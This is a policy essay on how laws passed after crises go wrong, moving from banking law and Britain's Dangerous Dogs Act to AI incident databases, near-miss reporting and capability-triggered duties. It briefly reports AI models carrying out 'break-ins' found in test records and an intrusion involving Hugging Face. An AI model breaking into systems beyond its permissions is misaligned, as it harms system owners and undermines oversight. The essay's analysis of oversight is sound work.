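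In her 2024 paper, Romano tested part of her theory on 25 important US banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She called a law crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three financial crises or within two years after that crisis ended. Then she counted the words that impose or limit obligations.

| | 10 crisis-driven laws | 15 other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" (average) | 1,220 | 339 |
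| Conditional words, such as "if", "except" and "unless" (average) | 612 | 218 |

The crisis-driven laws were much more restrictive and complicated. Both differences were statistically significant, though the sample was small. Because the test relied on dates, it could not show that a crisis caused any particular law. The counts also don't measure how well a law regulates. Romano acknowledges that a complicated banking system may need complicated rules and that more regulation can be good policy.

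Her figures also give limited support to the idea that Congress only acts after a crisis. Crisis periods cover about a quarter of the years in the sample. Congress passed important banking laws roughly twice as often in those periods, but still passed most of them in calmer years. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge, 2022) rated the importance of laws differently, by how often later sources cite them. The theory that major laws follow crises fitted securities laws well but banking laws much less so. Reformers who assume they must wait for a crash may therefore miss good opportunities.

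### The Dangerous Dogs Act

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is probably the best-known example of a hasty law. Parliament rushed it through after several fatal attacks, according to A-LAW's *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025). The Act's most famous section bans types of dog bred for fighting, and a court presumes that a dog is a banned type unless the owner proves otherwise. The British vets' associations, BVA and BSAVA (2023), object that this approach is not based on evidence.

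*Pavlovian innovation, pet solutions and economizing on rationality* (Hood and Lodge, 2005) names three possible explanations for such laws in its title. The labels suggest a reflex response to public alarm, a favourite remedy that its supporters attach to a new problem, and a shortcut by politicians with little time to think. It matters which one is right, because a waiting period might prevent a reflex but would do little against a pet solution, whose supporters are willing to wait. If the cause is politicians' lack of time, they would mainly need better options to choose from.

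The RSPCA's *Achieving effective dog control in the UK* reports that the number of people seeking hospital treatment for dog bites has doubled over about 20 years. This does not prove that the ban failed, since bites might have risen even faster without it, and the RSPCA campaigns against bans on types of dog. In 2023, after 32 years of criticism of the law, another series of fatal attacks caused a new scandal, and ministers responded by extending the law to a fifth type, the American bully XL. The prime minister promised the ban before officials had agreed on a legal definition of the dog.

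### How researchers choose their cases

Most of these studies begin with a disaster that led to a law, which makes them poor evidence about how often disasters lead to laws. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk* that they chose oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that regulation had typically followed, because they wanted to know how rules change after a crisis rather than whether they do. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have been followed by significant regulatory change. They also cite an acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

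The other studies have related weaknesses:

- *Romano's 2014 article* uses three examples that she considers mostly misguided, so it cannot show how common such failures are.
- *Her 2024 paper* is better because it includes laws passed in quiet years. But Congress legislated after all three crises, so the paper has no example of a crisis that led to nothing.
- *The Dangerous Dogs Act* is famous because people think it is a bad law. A hasty law that worked would attract less attention.

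This is less of a problem in Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes, which includes many disasters after which officials learned little. The research explains well how laws passed after disasters go wrong. But none of these studies compares early and late rules for the same danger to see which worked better, which is what a legislator choosing between them would most want to know.

### What AI incident databases can show

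A count of AI incidents might reveal a growing danger before a disaster. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on press reports. It held 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

Abraham and colleagues explain why counts of reported incidents alone cannot measure risk. If the count doubles, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested. To tell which, researchers need to know how much people use the systems and what share of incidents gets reported.

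Self-driving cars are a rare case in which researchers have much of this information. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every collision, and it also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. The press-based database had only 75 incidents with self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, and reports came on average 170 days after the event. It had no incidents for more than half of the months. Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources and concluded that statistical models of the press data were not enough to determine risk. They recommend that experts combine such data with their own knowledge to judge whether a harm is rare, spreading or established.

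Deepfake fraud has no equivalent of miles driven, so the researchers counted the programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools. That count is at best a rough guide to how many criminals use them. The researchers also describe how easily a weak figure can gain authority. In early 2026, the database's blog called deepfake fraud a standard business model, and four days later a newspaper headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

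In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz examined 480 incidents from the same database. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators detected 95 percent of them, while the companies' own monitoring detected only 24 incidents. The researchers warn that this gap may mainly reflect how incidents get into the database, since a fault that a company finds and quietly fixes seldom reaches the press. The figures therefore may not mean that companies rarely notice their own failures.

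Their most striking result needs even more caution. They found that 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents showed full or partial compliance with the EU AI Act's standard for monitoring products after sale, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. But the researchers judged compliance partly by how an incident had come to light, so internal detection counted in a company's favour. The monitoring duty had also not yet taken effect. The study is better evidence that public records rarely mention monitoring than that companies broke the law.

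A database built from news stories consists mostly of incidents that are already public, so a regulator who relied on it would be nearly as reactive as a legislator who reads the newspapers. The most serious incidents it misses are likely to be recorded in companies' own files. Anthropic, for instance, discovered its models' break-ins only when it searched its test records.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

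Some proposed remedies are meant to make laws easier to correct, on the assumption that Congress will pass them in a hurry. Romano recommends that laws passed in a crisis expire unless legislators renew them. An expiry date reverses the usual advantage of existing law, because the law's supporters have to win a second vote to keep it, when more is known. She would also let regulators waive requirements and test alternatives on a small scale.

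Romano argues that these measures could reduce mistakes at least a little. But an expiry date only forces legislators to decide again, and they may not decide better the second time.

Expiry is also particularly risky for safety laws, because a rule that prevents accidents leaves few victims to testify in its favour, and the companies it restricts will still be lobbying when it comes up for renewal. Project Impact ended under similar conditions. For AI, it would be safer to let technical details such as computing thresholds expire while keeping the power to inspect models and demand information.

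A scheduled review is gentler, because the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. But officials can hold a review and change nothing, and the Common Rule shows how long well-known faults can last. Reviews seem to work better when one body has the power to act on them, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. Kolt and colleagues note that the EU AI Act as a whole will be difficult to amend, but that the EU can update some important provisions without a new law. The Act doesn't make clear what evidence would justify adding a use of AI to the high-risk list or removing one. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a fault, since very detailed rules can't cover everything. But without an agreed trigger, the timing of an update may well depend on the next scandal.

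### Near misses and investigations

Compulsory reporting of near misses would address the shortage of evidence more directly, by giving regulators information about events that hurt nobody and so rarely appear in the press. California's collision reports suggest that AI companies would have to provide more than a list of incidents, because regulators also need to know how many tests a company ran or how many hours its agents worked. Without those figures, a careful company that looks for problems would appear more dangerous than a careless one.

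Companies may fear that their reports will be used in lawsuits, and regulators may receive thousands of trivial reports. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping routine reports confidential and asking for them in batches. It would still need to inspect some companies' records, since the companies that most need watching have the strongest reason to leave things out.

A standing investigation board would use such reports to establish causes. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes but does not write aviation rules. Its investigators can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Such a board would answer Coglianese and Carrigan's complaint that legislators act before they know what went wrong. Its permanent staff could also start work within hours, whereas an ad hoc panel first has to find members.

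But even with a board, lawmakers would be tempted to legislate before an investigation finished. A thorough investigation can take a year or more, and by then there may be too little political support to pass a law. Early factual reports would help, even if they didn't identify the cause. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, an independent timeline published within two weeks could have informed the debate about a kill switch.

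### Duties that begin at a measured capability

Legislators could also decide now what developers must do if a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. This is the most direct answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Congress would act while the duty is still hypothetical and companies have less to lose, but the duty would cost little beyond testing unless a model reached that level.

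However, the trigger has to be a good measure of danger. The computing thresholds in the European and Californian laws are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Direct tests of what a model can do are more relevant, but companies may run them badly or stop before they find an unwelcome result, so outsiders would have to conduct or repeat them.

AI can also improve too quickly for a yearly test. Kolt and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored 2 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored over 25 percent, although the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had since reached 94 percent. If a dangerous ability improved at that speed, a developer would need to test during training as well as before release.

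Even good triggers cover only the dangers that someone has thought to measure. They work much better for hacking and biological weapons than for emotional dependence, which has as much to do with the user as with the model.

### A commission and drafts made in advance

Zoë Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (October 2026) proposed a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, companies and independent experts that would issue its first report within six months. The commission would consider the government's role, the duties of developers and users, information sharing, and agreements with other countries, including China.

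Baird's main precedent is the response to September 11. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then headed, set up a task force on how intelligence agencies could share information. The task force produced a plan within six months, and the official 9/11 Commission later incorporated its findings, some of which became law. Baird has an obvious interest in presenting this as a success, but it does show how a detailed plan can end up in legislation, although this one was made after a disaster.

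Baird's other precedent is more relevant to anticipating harm, but less reassuring. Years before most Americans took terrorism seriously, a post-Cold War commission advised the intelligence agencies to turn towards new threats such as this one, but the September 11 attacks still happened. Foresight is of limited use unless someone has to act on it. Congress could require the government to respond publicly to each of an AI commission's recommendations, as it did for the National Commission in 1974. A commission can also become an excuse for delay. She tries to avoid this by calling for independent reviewers inside AI companies immediately.

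Whether or not Congress creates a commission, somebody should have good proposals ready when the next policy window opens, and those proposals should be checked beforehand. The drafters of Sarbanes-Oxley had plenty of ready-made ideas, but by Romano's account, few people had checked whether those ideas worked or suited the problem.

Britain's pandemic reform of insolvency law shows that even having a plan ready may not be enough. The government had prepared changes before COVID-19, but the law it rushed through in 2020 differed from them in important ways. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* concludes that policymakers had not worked out carefully enough how the new options would fit with existing procedures, and recommends doing that work before a crisis.

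For AI, this means testing a draft bill against several disasters, not just the one its sponsors have in mind. Sponsors of the 2026 federal bills could start by asking how each bill would have dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion, a theft of model weights, a biological attack with help from a chatbot, and a harm that builds up over ten years without making the news. Katrina shows why the list should include extreme cases. Bennear (2017) recounts in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* that investigators found engineers had designed New Orleans's levees for "standard" hurricanes and not for the most severe storms.
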